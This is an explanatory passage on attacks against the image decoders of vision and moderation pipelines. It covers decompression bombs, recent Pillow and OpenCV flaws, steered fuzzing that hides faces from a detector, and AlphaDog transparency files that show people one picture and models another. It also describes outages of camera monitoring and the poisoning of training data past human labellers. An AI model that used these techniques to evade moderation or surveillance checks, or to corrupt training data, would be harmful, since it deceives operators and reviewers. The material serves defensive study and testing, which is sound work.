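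A decoder can also loop endlessly by following references that lead back to where it started. A PDF ends with a section called a trailer, which may point to an earlier trailer. Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) describes a fix for a trailer that points to itself, or to another that leads back to it. Pillow now detects these loops by keeping a list of the trailers it has visited.

### Small files, huge pictures

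The single-colour PNG described earlier, a decompression bomb of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, needs 7.5 GB of memory at three bytes per pixel. A vision pipeline often makes a second copy, which takes another 30 GB if the pipeline converts the colour values to 32-bit floating-point numbers before shrinking the picture.

WebP files can expand by an even larger factor than PNG files. *Decompression Bomb* (nchika, 2026), a Japanese technical note credited to a language model, describes making a WebP file of 16,383 by 16,383 pixels that took up only 10.3 kilobytes. At three bytes per pixel, it expands to about 805 million bytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the file. A limit on upload size does not stop a file this small.

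Pillow limits the number of pixels in an image. Pillow's *Security* states that an image above the limit causes a warning, and only an image above twice the limit causes an error. Pillow still decodes images between these two thresholds unless the developer turns the warning into an error.

Counting pixels also misses bombs whose pictures are small. Docker's *CVE-2026-46599* describes a TIFF decoder for the programming language Go that set no limit on how much data it would decompress. A file with a low width and height, and few bytes on disk, could still make it decompress a large amount of data. Pillow had a similar flaw with FITS, a format used in astronomy. It decompressed everything in the file, even when the picture needed only a fraction of the data. Pillow 12.2.0 stops once it has enough data for the picture.

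An image file can exhaust processor time as well as memory. Pillow's security page warns that a large picture within the limit can still overload a processor during high-quality resizing, a step that almost every vision pipeline includes. It also lists files that can exhaust a machine before it decodes any pixels: a TIFF with long chains of directories, a PNG with very many text chunks, or an animation with too many frames.

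### What one bad file does to the rest

The damage from one failure depends on what else the process was doing. If a decoder reports an error in the normal way, a Python program can catch it, skip the file and continue, so Pillow's developers ask people not to report unexpected Python errors as denial of service. But if a memory error occurs in C code, the operating system ends the whole process before Python can catch the error.

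If a moderation service handles pictures in batches of 64 and one picture crashes the decoder, the service also loses its work on the other 63 and on any other requests in the same process. Many services put unfinished work back in a queue, so the next process opens the same file and crashes too. TensorFlow's security policy mentions automatic restarts as a remedy when one model brings down a shared server, but restarts help against a bad file only if something removes it from the queue.

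Large training runs read millions of files, so even a very rare fault is likely to come up. In PyTorch, separate worker processes usually load the images, and if one crashes, the training run normally stops with an error. The team can resume from the last saved copy of the model but loses the work done since then. If the resumed run restores the same random order of files, it will reach the same image and stop again.

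A worker that hangs can be worse than one that crashes, because PyTorch by default sets no time limit when it waits for data. Hundreds of expensive processors may sit idle until someone checks the progress chart. The cause also isn't easy to find, because a hung process doesn't report which file it was reading.

The outage may be the whole purpose of an attack on a monitoring system. Someone who wants to get past a camera could stop the software for five minutes instead of making it mistake a person for a dog. If the software takes ten seconds to restart and the attacker can send a bad file every ten seconds, the system stays down for as long as the attacker keeps sending them.

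The operator also has to decide what happens to new pictures during the outage. Publishing uploads when the classifier doesn't answer lets the attacker switch moderation off, while holding them back lets the attacker block everyone's uploads. A site for children's drawings might choose differently from a news agency.

### The same errors in 2025 and 2026

Recent advisories show that developers still make these mistakes, sometimes in code that already contains the right check. One such mistake affected torchvision's GIF decoder. GIF files store compressed data in small blocks, each preceded by its length. NVD's *CVE-2026-65918 Detail* (2026) reports that torchvision versions up to 0.28.0 copied the requested number of bytes even if the file ended sooner.

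According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-65918* (2026), an AI-generated analysis, the code correctly limited the length to the smaller of the number of bytes requested and the number left, but then passed the requested length to the copying function by mistake. If the decoder requested 200 bytes and only 50 remained, it read 150 bytes of unrelated memory. That can crash the program or let other data into the picture. A GIF that breaks off early is enough to trigger the flaw, so an interrupted download could do it without an attacker. The developers merged the fix in June 2026.

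Lutra Security's *OpenEXR has heap-buffer-overflow via signed integer underflow in ImfContextInit.cpp* (2026) describes a new flaw in OpenEXR, which was already in Xiao and colleagues' table. A subtraction could give a negative result, which the program then passed to a function that accepts only positive lengths. The conversion turns −1 into the largest number the type can hold, about 18 quintillion on a 64-bit machine, and the program tries to copy that many bytes.

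OpenCV's most serious recent flaw in image reading was in versions 4.10.0 and 4.11.0, which used a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, before storing an address in it. The pointer still held whatever an earlier part of the program had left there. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53644* (2025) reports that a crafted JPEG could therefore make OpenCV write to an arbitrary place on the heap. Checking the numbers in the file against each other would not necessarily have prevented this, because the fault was in how OpenCV handled its own pointer. Version 4.12.0 fixed it in July 2025.

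TensorFlow looks much better at first sight. The newest entry in *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a public list, dates from February 2026 and concerns how TensorFlow searches for a library on disk. The entry before it is from 2024. Some image flaws have 2026 numbers in other databases, but a flaw can be older than its number suggests. OSV's entry on the long GIF recording describes the bug from 2023, and its *PYSEC-2026-2809* (2026) describes an invalid write in OpenCV from 2017.

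TensorFlow's list may be short partly because of what the project counts. Its security policy classes PNG, BMP and GIF files from strangers as safe and recommends running the decoders for all other image formats, including JPEG, in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. The policy excludes problems that arise only when someone ignores this advice, so a flaw in decoding JPEG, the usual format for photographs, might never become a TensorFlow advisory.

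Pillow had many recorded vulnerabilities in 2026, and several involved earlier fixes. Until February, a crafted Photoshop file could make Pillow write outside its buffer. Pillow 12.1.1 then began rejecting negative positions for the tiles that make up a picture (Coopersmith, 2026, *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990*). The new check didn't account for integer overflow, so a file with suitably large numbers could still get past it until Pillow fixed the check in April.

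A security fix can also create a new fault. Pillow 8.2.0, released in 2021, changed how it adds up the widths of colour components in JPEG 2000 files. The new code carried the total over from one tile to the next, so decoding a picture with many tiles could use far more memory than necessary. The developers corrected this only in July 2026.

In other cases, Pillow had a working check that some of its code never used. NixOS's *Pillow* lists four advisories about the limit on decompression bombs. Three concern fonts, which Pillow turns into small pictures, and the fourth concerns the rarely used GD file format. In all four cases, the code took dimensions from a file and reserved memory without calling the function that enforces the limit. The practical danger was probably small, because most vision pipelines never load untrusted fonts and Pillow opens GD files only when a program explicitly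 asks for that format. But a developer who had read about the limit would have had no reason to suspect that some code skipped it.

Pillow 13.0.0 followed in October 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports fixes for flaws in EPS, JPEG and TIFF handling, including some that allowed commands to be run through Ghostscript. TrustList's *Pillow 13.0.0 closes 39 more flaws, two of them rated critical* reports 39 advisories in addition to an overflow in the copy of OpenJPEG that ships with Pillow. One of the advisories covers a flaw that allowed code execution from a single crafted file in FlashPix, a format from the 1990s that few people have used since. The number of advisories depends partly on how hard people have looked for flaws, so it doesn't prove that Pillow is getting worse or that a library with fewer advisories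 is safer. But a vision system with a year-old copy of Pillow has dozens of publicly documented flaws in the code that opens its images.

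## How such files are found

Changing just two bytes of a 3-megabyte photograph can produce about 3 × 10¹⁷ different files, and a computer that tested a thousand of them per second would need about nine million years to test them all. Anyone looking for a file that breaks a decoder therefore needs a way to pick out promising changes. The usual method is fuzzing guided by code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run. In 2026, AI systems that read source code also found flaws in several image libraries.

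### Coverage-guided fuzzing

The fuzzing tool, or fuzzer, starts with a seed file, usually an ordinary picture that the decoder opens without trouble. It makes many copies and randomly alters (mutates) each one. It may flip a few bits, overwrite a number with zero or the largest value that fits, delete a block of bytes, or paste in part of another file. A small program called a harness then passes each altered copy to the decoder.

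During each run, the fuzzer records which branches the decoder takes. A branch is a point where the program chooses what to do next based on the data, such as whether to read a palette. If an altered file reaches a branch that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and uses it as a new seed. It discards most of the others.

The palette overflow in OpenCV's BMP reader shows why this helps. Suppose the seed is a BMP with 24 bits per pixel, which needs no palette. An altered copy causes the overflow only if it has 8 bits per pixel and a colour count above 256, and random changes would rarely hit both fields at once. A coverage-guided fuzzer can reach the overflow in two steps. When a mutation happens to change the 24 to an 8, the decoder enters its palette code for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps the file even though it doesn't cause the overflow. A later mutation only has to raise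 the colour count above 256.

If the decoder crashes or exceeds a time limit, the fuzzer saves the file and logs the failure. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the free fuzzer that Stevens and colleagues used, tries to separate new crashes from repeats of the same bug. Some memory errors don't cause a crash, such as a write to memory that nothing else is using. To catch these, developers often build the decoder with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it accesses memory outside a block.

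### Why fuzzers miss wrong predictions

An ordinary fuzzer counts a run as a failure only if the program crashes or hangs. If the decoder turns a photograph of a dog into grey stripes and the model labels it "radiator", the program finishes normally and the fuzzer moves on to the next file. This is a silent failure, a wrong prediction with no crash or error message.

Coverage is also a poor guide inside a neural network. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pictures of a 3 and an 8 produce different numbers, but almost every image goes through the same layers of calculation and so follows the same path through the code. After the first picture, coverage barely helps the fuzzer choose between mutations. The fuzzer could miss even a simple error such as division by zero, because the error may depend on a particular value,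 with no new branch to guide the fuzzer towards it.

Coverage-guided fuzzing suits the decoder D in the formula f(T(D(b))) because the file's bytes determine which code the decoder runs. Testers learn much less from it about the model f.

### Steered fuzzing

Stevens and colleagues used AFL to find wrong predictions by turning them into crashes. They changed the program being tested, a sample face detector that comes with OpenCV, without modifying AFL. They call the method steered fuzzing.

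OpenCV crashed on what the researchers call a "disturbingly large number" of altered images, but those crashes were a distraction here. To hide them, the researchers wrapped the parsing code in a handler that catches the operating system's signal for an illegal memory access and ends the program normally. They then added a check after face detection that deliberately crashes the program, by writing to an invalid address, if the detector has found no faces.

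| What happens to the altered file | What AFL records |
|---|---|
| OpenCV crashes while parsing it | normal exit |
| The detector finds a face | normal exit |
| The detector finds no face | crash |

The search started from a head-and-shoulders photograph in which the detector found a face. After 10.1 million mutations, AFL produced a JPEG that OpenCV rendered wrongly, so the detector missed the face. Google Photos showed the face clearly in the same file. At 100 files per second, a search of that length would take about 28 hours. In all five trials, the method produced photographs that trigger the rendering bug.

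An artificial crash alone doesn't prove that the decoder is at fault. AFL also records one when a mutation destroys the face no matter which program opens the file, because the detector then has nothing to find. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to open the file in other software, as the researchers did with Google Photos. They don't report how many files they discarded at this stage.

Stevens and colleagues stress that the attack doesn't depend on the trained model. This is plausible because any detector that loads the file through OpenCV receives the same damaged picture. But they tried only one detector, and a better one might recognise a face in a partly damaged picture.

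The paper used OpenCV's sample program, whose detector is a cascade rather than a neural network. A cascade runs a series of quick tests on each region of the picture and drops the region as soon as it fails one, so the path through the code varies with the picture. A neural network's path would vary less, giving AFL less guidance. This may not matter much, since the bug was in the decoder, where coverage guidance works well, but the paper doesn't test this.

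### Seven bugs in four programs

The researchers found seven bugs, three of them in OpenCV.

| Software | Flaw | Reported effect | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | heap corruption when releasing an image's memory | code execution | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | heap corruption when releasing an image's memory | denial of service | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | wrong rendering of some JPEG files | missed face | none |
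| libarchive | heap corruption from a crafted archive | code execution | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | write outside the intended memory | samples put in the wrong groups | none |
| Malheur | loss of precision | none achieved | none |
| scikit-learn | loss of precision | wrong predictions | none |

The paper marks CVE-2016-1516 as exploited and lists code execution as its impact. It supports this by citing other people's attacks on similar image code, but it doesn't describe anyone taking over a machine through OpenCV.

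The bug with the most unusual effect is unrelated to images. It is in Malheur, a program that sorts malware into families. Malheur reads reports of what each malware sample did in a test environment, often from archives opened with libarchive, and turns each report into a set of numbers called features. A faulty line in Malheur wrote to a memory position that depended on the input file, so a corrupted archive could make it write into the features of samples that other people had submitted.

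To find such an archive, the researchers made the program crash whenever the write was about to alter the stored features. A single file was enough to change data that the attacker hadn't supplied. An attacker could use this to hide a malicious program in a harmless group or overwhelm analysts with false reports. The paper doesn't demonstrate a similar attack on a vision service.

The two precision bugs arise because a computer stores numbers with a limited count of digits and may drop some when converting them to another type. Malheur calculated some values with 64 bits and then stored them with 32. The researchers made the program crash whenever a conversion lost more than a chosen amount, but steered fuzzing found no loss large enough to change the grouping.

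The researchers had more success with scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. Mixed number types in the training data passed the library's checks, and very large values then lost enough precision to change a regression model drastically. The researchers found this flaw by reading the source code, because the fuzzer AFL didn't work with Python.

Steered fuzzing also needs the source code, because the tester has to insert checks and rebuild the program. An attacker can do that with OpenCV, but not with a company's private software. The evidence that steered fuzzing can hide a face comes from five trials on one detection program, and the paper doesn't say whether they used different photographs. The researchers also switched ASLR off for the Malheur exploit, so on a normal machine an attacker would first need a leaked memory address.

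### Comparing decoders

In differential testing, the tester gives one file to several decoders and compares the pixels, which can reveal wrong pictures without using a detector. With two decoders D₁ and D₂, the tester looks for a file b for which D₁(b) and D₂(b) differ by more than some tolerance. The tester doesn't need to know the correct picture beforehand. A large disagreement means either that one of the decoders is wrong or that the file is malformed and the decoders repaired it differently.

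Xiao and colleagues came close to differential testing in 2017, but they report no systematic comparison. They noticed that deep learning frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes parsed images inconsistently, and warned that an attacker could use this to pollute training data without alerting the people in charge of it. Stevens and colleagues' check against Google Photos was a differential test, but they did it by eye, on a file they had already found by steered fuzzing.

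The tolerance is difficult to choose. Two sound JPEG decoders may round differently, so a difference of one or two brightness levels out of 255 is usually insignificant. But an average over the whole picture can hide a large local difference. If two decoders differ by 200 levels in a square of 100 by 100 pixels and agree everywhere else in a 12-megapixel photograph, the average difference is only 0.17 levels, less than rounding might cause. Comparing the pictures block by block would reveal the square. Comparing them again after shrinking is also useful, because the model receives the smaller version.

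The tester also has to allow for harmless differences, such as OpenCV's blue-green-red order or an orientation tag that only one program applies. The decoders need to be independent, because if Pillow and OpenCV both use libjpeg-turbo, a bug in that library can damage both pictures in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the bug.

Testers can also combine differential testing with fuzzing by inserting an artificial crash that occurs when two decoders disagree. Stevens and colleagues similarly inserted a crash that occurred when a face was missing. Comparing decoders would fix a weakness of their method, because a mutation that removes the face from both decoders' output would no longer count as a success.

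### Continuous fuzzing

Developers keep changing image libraries, so a single round of fuzzing soon goes out of date. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service launched in late 2016, fuzzes open-source projects continuously. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was fuzzing 47 projects with 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025 it had found over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, a secondhand summary. Image libraries account for only part of these totals.

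OffSeq's *Openexr* (2026) describes a crash that OSS-Fuzz found in versions 3.5.0 to 3.5.3 of OpenEXR, the library for film images in which Xiao and colleagues had found a crash nine years earlier. The program read from an invalid address while disposing of an object. The object's name suggests that it belongs to OpenJPH, a separate library for a newer form of JPEG 2000 compression. A fix was available when the entry appeared on 10 November 2026, and OffSeq's AI-generated analysis found no evidence of attacks or of anything worse than a crash. OffSeq also lists four heap buffer overflows in OpenEXR published between October 2025 and May 2026.

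A fuzzer can test only the code that its harness calls. Pillow, for instance, had an overflow that went unfixed from 2013 until version 13.0.0. The Hacker News reports that the overflow occurs when a program saves a compressed TIFF to memory instead of to disk. A harness that only opens images would never run the code that saves them.

Harnesses can have bugs too. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed fixes, 45 of which were verified or merged. The audit also exposed a 25-year-old out-of-bounds read in the encryption library OpenSSL. FuzzingBrain then generated 472 new harnesses for 58 libraries used in the Chromium browser, including libwebp, and reported 30 vulnerabilities to the libraries' developers.

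Google had already used a language model to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reported the results in November 2024, including another OpenSSL flaw, which had been there for two decades. The model chose which code to test, and an ordinary fuzzer tested it.

### AI systems that read the code

A language model can also look for flaws directly by reading the source code and pointing out places where a check seems to be missing. If it can run programs, it may then build a file and test whether the file triggers the suspected fault.

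Anthropic has used its Claude models in this way on many open-source projects. One of the flaws Claude found was CVE-2026-112403 in Pillow, where making a thumbnail of a crafted lossless JPEG, an uncommon variant of the format that keeps every pixel value exactly, overflowed a buffer. According to The Hacker News, the advisory reports a crash and no code execution. The security firm Ada Logics validated the flaw manually, and Pillow fixed it in version 13.0.0 on 16 October 2026. A vision pipeline that shrinks its images in another way may never run the faulty code.

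Anthropic (2026) also lists memory errors in ImageMagick's drawing code, libvips's photo metadata reader, and OpenEXR. None of the image flaws on its public CVE list resembles the JPEG that hid a face from OpenCV by making the decoder produce the wrong picture without crashing.

Three reports on libjxl, a library for the newer JPEG XL format, show how the evidence for findings varies. For Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl*, the decoder's fuzzing harness exited with an error when it opened a test file. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-3CJT2BP4 · libjxl* describes an overflow in the code that reconstructs a JPEG file, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WG9N02WM · libjxl* describes an encoder buffer that is too small for pictures with more than 8 bits of depth. Claude found these two flaws by analysing the code, and nobody had yet reproduced them by running the program. A maintainer who receives such a report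 has to check its reasoning against the code.

The best available comparison between AI and fuzzing concerns V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) covers six months of results from two tools that Google runs regularly. BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This way of counting tends to understate the overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments. On either estimate, each approach finds flaws that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both. Image decoders differ greatly from JavaScript engines, so the proportions may not be the same for them.

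### How many findings are real

Anthropic publishes running totals for its whole programme, most of which is unrelated to images. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
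| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the outside firms had rejected only 367 of the findings they reviewed, a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample, and the rate could be quite different among the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without this outside check.

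A confirmed finding isn't always useful to the maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed total includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of its reports turned out to duplicate one another.

Other organisations' figures suggest that more filtering may be needed. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs from an AI-assisted search of 70 codebases and has confirmation for 1,357 (67%) of them. Some of the rest may be waiting for an answer. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

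Google's *From finding to fixing* is more critical. It says that scanners relying purely on AI agents often have a high false-positive rate, and that scanning large codebases continuously with the strongest models costs too much. Google is promoting an alternative in which OSS-Fuzz finds a flaw and an AI system called CodeMender helps write the patch. When a fuzzer finds a crash, it also provides the file that caused it, which the maintainer can run to check the report.

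### The maintainers' workload

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Patches normally lag behind reports, but some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design fixes.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, describes one such delivery in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Curl had signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service at the end of October. On 5 November a single automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low, as well as 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding had its own report and a way to reproduce it, and many came with a suggested patch. Nearly two weeks later the project hadn't yet analysed the ordinary bugs.

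Security reports about the Python language itself have risen similarly. Van Kemenade (2026), in *Security: line goes up*, counts 18 reports through GitHub in the second half of 2024, 41 in 2025, and 175 in the first half of 2026. The increase is partly due to people reporting through GitHub instead of by email, which the team has only fairly recently encouraged. But email discussions also rose, from about 15 a month to about 50. Many of the reports turn out to be ordinary bugs or not bugs at all, and someone has to read them to find that out.

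A large company can put more people and machines on the problem. With the help of AI, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined (Paganini, 2026, *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*). Image libraries such as Pillow have far fewer people working on them. stack.watch's *Python Pillow* lists 39 published vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024, with 2024 incomplete, and TrustList lists 39 advisories for version 13.0.0 alone.

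Ignoring the reports wouldn't make the flaws harder to find. Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, someone else would probably have found the same problems, because many people now have capable models and the software to run them. Some of those people will be attackers, who have no reason to tell the maintainer.

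## Files that decode to different pictures

Decoder disagreement means that two programs, or two runs of one program, produce different pictures from the same file. Let D₁ be the image viewer of the person who checks a file b, and D₂ the decoder in the vision pipeline. They disagree if

D₁(b) ≠ D₂(b)

Most disagreement is trivial, such as a rounding difference of one brightness level. It becomes a security problem when it is large enough to change the model's answer:

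f(T(D₁(b))) ≠ f(T(D₂(b)))

Two programs can decode the same image file to different pictures, so a person may approve a photograph of a dog while the model classifies something else. This can happen without a bug in either program, because image formats leave several decisions to the software that opens the file.

### Where the differences come from

Decoders have the most freedom in how they handle damaged data. The JPEG standard, for example, mostly leaves recovery to the decoder. A JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and records the average brightness of most blocks as a difference from the previous block. If damage makes one block 60 levels too bright, the blocks after it are also too bright, until the decoder reaches an optional restart marker, which resets the value that the differences are added to. Suppose the damage occurs just above the dog's head. One decoder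 may return a washed-out dog, another may fill the rest of the picture with grey, and a stricter one may reject the file.

Someone can also make a file contradict itself on purpose. The PNG format allows only one palette, so a file with two is malformed. A program that keeps the first palette might show a red sign where a program that keeps the second shows a green one.

Transparency can make programs produce different pictures from the same well-formed file. A PNG can give each pixel an alpha value, which sets how much of the background shows through, but the program displaying it normally chooses the background. A logo with black letters often has black stored in its transparent pixels too. A browser shows black letters on white, while a pipeline that discards the alpha values gives the model a solid black rectangle.

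An orientation tag in an image file can rotate the picture, turning a 6 into a 9. OpenCV applies the tag by default, but Pillow applies it only if the program calls a separate function, so the same file can produce different pictures in the two libraries. The file is well formed unless it contains two orientation tags that contradict each other.

A colour profile defines which colours the stored numbers stand for. Browsers generally apply it, but many vision pipelines ignore it. When a pipeline ignores the profile of an ordinary phone photograph, the model gets slightly duller colours than a person sees. But a valid profile can also swap red and green, so that a person sees a red light where the model gets a green one.

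Some files hold several pictures. An animated PNG may include a still picture for programs that can't play animations, and the format doesn't require the still to appear in the animation. A reviewer's browser can therefore play a cartoon while the pipeline decodes a still that the reviewer never sees. Photographs often contain a small preview, which a file manager may show in place of the main picture. A preview that shows something else makes the file inconsistent, but most decoders will still accept it.

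Other differences come from assumptions in the pipeline. AI Village's *Beyond Adversarial Learning*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes an inspection of new image and speech applications that made strong assumptions about the format of their input. Attackers could exploit these assumptions to change the result without any adversarial learning. The abstract names no applications, but suppose a digit classifier takes 784 bytes of greyscale pixels and treats them as 28 rows of 28. A well-formed picture 56 pixels wide and 14 high also has 784 bytes, but each of its rows fills two rows of the classifier's grid, which interleaves the left and right halves of the digit.

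Colour channels are also easy to confuse. According to Pillow's *12.0.0 (2025-10-15)* (2025), pixel values contain no information about palettes or colour spaces, so a program can read red, green and blue values as if they were brightness and colour difference. This turns a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) bright green, about (76, 255, 28). JPEG files can use either form, and if the marker that identifies the form is missing, the decoder has to guess which one the file uses.

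Converting a file can also change its pixel values. According to *13.0.0*, Pillow's draft release notes, Pillow used to clip 32-bit pixel values to 16 bits when saving them as PNG. Values of 70,000 and 90,000 would both have become 65,535, so someone checking the PNG copy could miss detail in the original. The new version no longer does this silently.

### What changing the decoder does to accuracy

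Decoders also produce slightly different pixels from undamaged photographs. A JPEG stores each block of pixels as a mixture of wave patterns, which the decoder turns back into pixels using the inverse discrete cosine transform. *RobustMQ* (2023) attributes the differences between libraries to how they implement this step. Some use a faster version that slightly reduces image quality.

*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) presents a benchmark built from ImageNet pictures decoded with Pillow, OpenCV and the video tool FFmpeg. The decoded pictures are saved as arrays instead of JPEG files to make the tests reproducible.

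*SysNoise* (2023) gives the most detailed measurements. The researchers prepared the training pictures for more than 20 image classifiers with NVIDIA's DALI software, then tested the classifiers with other decoders. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 76.39% by an average of 0.98 percentage points. The loss was 1.98 points for a very small ResNet and 0.11 for a large Swin Transformer, a newer design. For object detectors, the loss was 0.04 points or less.

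The paper's headline figure is much larger, a drop of up to 9.97 points in classification for a tiny microcontroller model. Most of that drop came from changes other than the decoder, including the resizing method and the model's numerical precision. Changing only the decoder lowered that model's score by 0.41 points on average.

A separate experiment trained ResNet-50 with one decoder at a time and tested it with all three. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

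| Decoder in training | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.43 | 76.43 | 75.31 |
| OpenCV | 76.51 | 76.51 | 75.37 |
| FFmpeg | 75.73 | 75.66 | 76.32 |
| a random choice of the three | 76.53 | 76.52 | 76.41 |

The model trained with FFmpeg also did best with it, so the loss comes from changing decoders between training and use, not simply from FFmpeg being a worse decoder. Pillow and OpenCV are almost interchangeable here, probably because both usually rely on libjpeg-turbo. Mixing the decoders during training nearly removed the loss.

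Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial perturbations, made models more sensitive to differences between decoders. A method that adapts the model to new data during use also did, raising ResNet-50's loss from 0.98 to 4.81 points.

These figures describe accidental errors. A loss of 0.98 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures means a net increase of 490 wrong answers, which may matter to a company that runs a classifier. But nobody chose which pictures would fail or which labels they would get, and an attacker usually wants one particular picture to get one particular label every time.

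### AlphaDog: one picture for people, another for models

Xia and Chen, in *AlphaDog*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in 2025, achieved that kind of control with transparency. If 0 is black and 1 is white, an image viewer calculates the brightness of each pixel as

shown = A × stored + (1 − A) × background

A is the pixel's alpha value, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for opaque. If a pixel has a stored brightness of 0.1 and an alpha of one third, the viewer shows it on a white background as 0.7, a light grey. A pipeline that discards alpha gives the model 0.1, which is almost black. By choosing the alpha of every pixel, Xia and Chen could make a file that displays as a picture of a cat but reaches the model as a picture of a husky.

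Blending with white can only lighten a pixel, so the picture people see must be at least as light as the hidden one at every point, or the hidden one starts to show through. To prevent this, the researchers kept the hidden picture within the darkest fifth of the brightness range. The method also works only on grey pictures, or on grey areas of colour pictures, because a pixel's single alpha value can't adjust red, green and blue separately.

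The researchers read the image-loading code of 80 open-source models and tested 20 commercial services by submitting files. Of the 100 systems, 98 discarded the alpha values. The other two, Google's Bard chatbot and the Google Cloud Vision service, blended the picture with a plain background. The researchers made 500 files specifically for systems that do this. The other 6,000 files were 2,000 PNGs and 1,000 each in TIFF, WebP, SVG and GIF. The reported success rate was 100% wherever a system could open the format, and PNG files worked on every system.

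| What a person saw | System | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a 20 mph sign in a colour street scene | ChatGPT-4 | 75 mph |
| a cat | IMAGERecognize | husky, 100% confidence |
| Joe Biden | Amazon Rekognition | Barack Obama, 99.9% confidence |
| an X-ray of a healthy hand | Google Bard | a dislocation |

The success rate is less surprising given that the model receives a clear picture of a husky, so "husky" is the correct answer for those pixels. Xia and Chen also report 100% confidence, but the Biden example shows that this can't be literally true of every file. The 80 open models aren't independent tests, because at least 15 of them are versions of one detector, YOLOv3, and the main libraries for loading images were OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. The result is good evidence that a few ways of loading images were very common. The tests date from around 2023, and the services may have changed since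 then. Google, Amazon and Microsoft told the researchers that they were addressing the problem.

The evidence that people don't notice comes partly from 20 volunteers recruited at a US university, who all identified the intended picture and saw nothing odd. That is a small group. How the picture looks also depends on the background behind it. Browsers usually use white, but Windows 10 Photos and Preview on the Mac use grey. On grey, the researchers report a mean squared error below 0.08 between the intended and displayed pictures, which they count as stealthy. The square root of 0.08 is 0.28, so a file near that limit could have a typical error of more than a quarter of the range from black to white. Most of this is probably a general darkening, which would look strange but wouldn't necessarily reveal the husky.

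Their defence is a detector that compares the brightness of the pictures a file can produce. It removes the alpha values to get the picture the model receives, then blends the file with 256 backgrounds from black to white to get the pictures a person might see. It counts the pixels of each brightness in each picture and flags the file if the counts for any pair of pictures overlap by less than about 5%. In a test on 1,000 ordinary PNGs and 1,000 attack files, it made no mistakes. Developers can build it into the pipeline or run it separately in front of the model.

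Xia and Chen argue that an attacker can't evade the detector, because more overlap would make the hidden picture visible. That is convincing if the hidden picture fills the whole file. But if the altered sign covers only 2% of a street scene, 98% of the pixels are the same in both versions, so a count over the whole picture would probably miss the change. The detector could also flag harmless files, such as the black logo described earlier, which has almost no overlap on a white background if its letters cover only 3% of the area. That alarm would still be useful, because the model would receive a black rectangle.

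AlphaDog's files are well formed, so a filter for malformed files would let them through. Its 100% success rate may not hold for malformed files, because the outcome there depends on how each decoder handles the error. The closest comparison is the JPEG that Stevens and colleagues found, in which OpenCV missed a face that Google Photos showed. Their search produced a badly rendered picture, whereas AlphaDog lets the attacker choose the picture the model receives. Image-scaling attacks also hide a second picture, but they depend on how the pipeline shrinks the image.

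### Training pictures that pass human review

Suppose a company pays people to label photographs of road signs in a web browser. An attacker contributes a file that the browser shows as a 20 mph sign but the training software decodes as a 75 mph sign. The labeller types "20", so the model trains on a 75 mph sign labelled "20". The attacker doesn't need access to the labels, because an honest labeller supplies the wrong one. A second labeller using the same browser would confirm the label, whereas in ordinary data poisoning anyone who opens a mislabelled file can see the mistake.

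Xiao and colleagues warned about this kind of poisoning in 2017 but didn't test it by training a model. They also noted that if a model keeps misclassifying one group of pictures, it is hard to tell whether someone manipulated the training data or the model hasn't had enough training. Xia and Chen list poisoning among the uses of AlphaDog, but the success rates they report come from models that were already trained, so they don't indicate how many poisoned files a training run would need.

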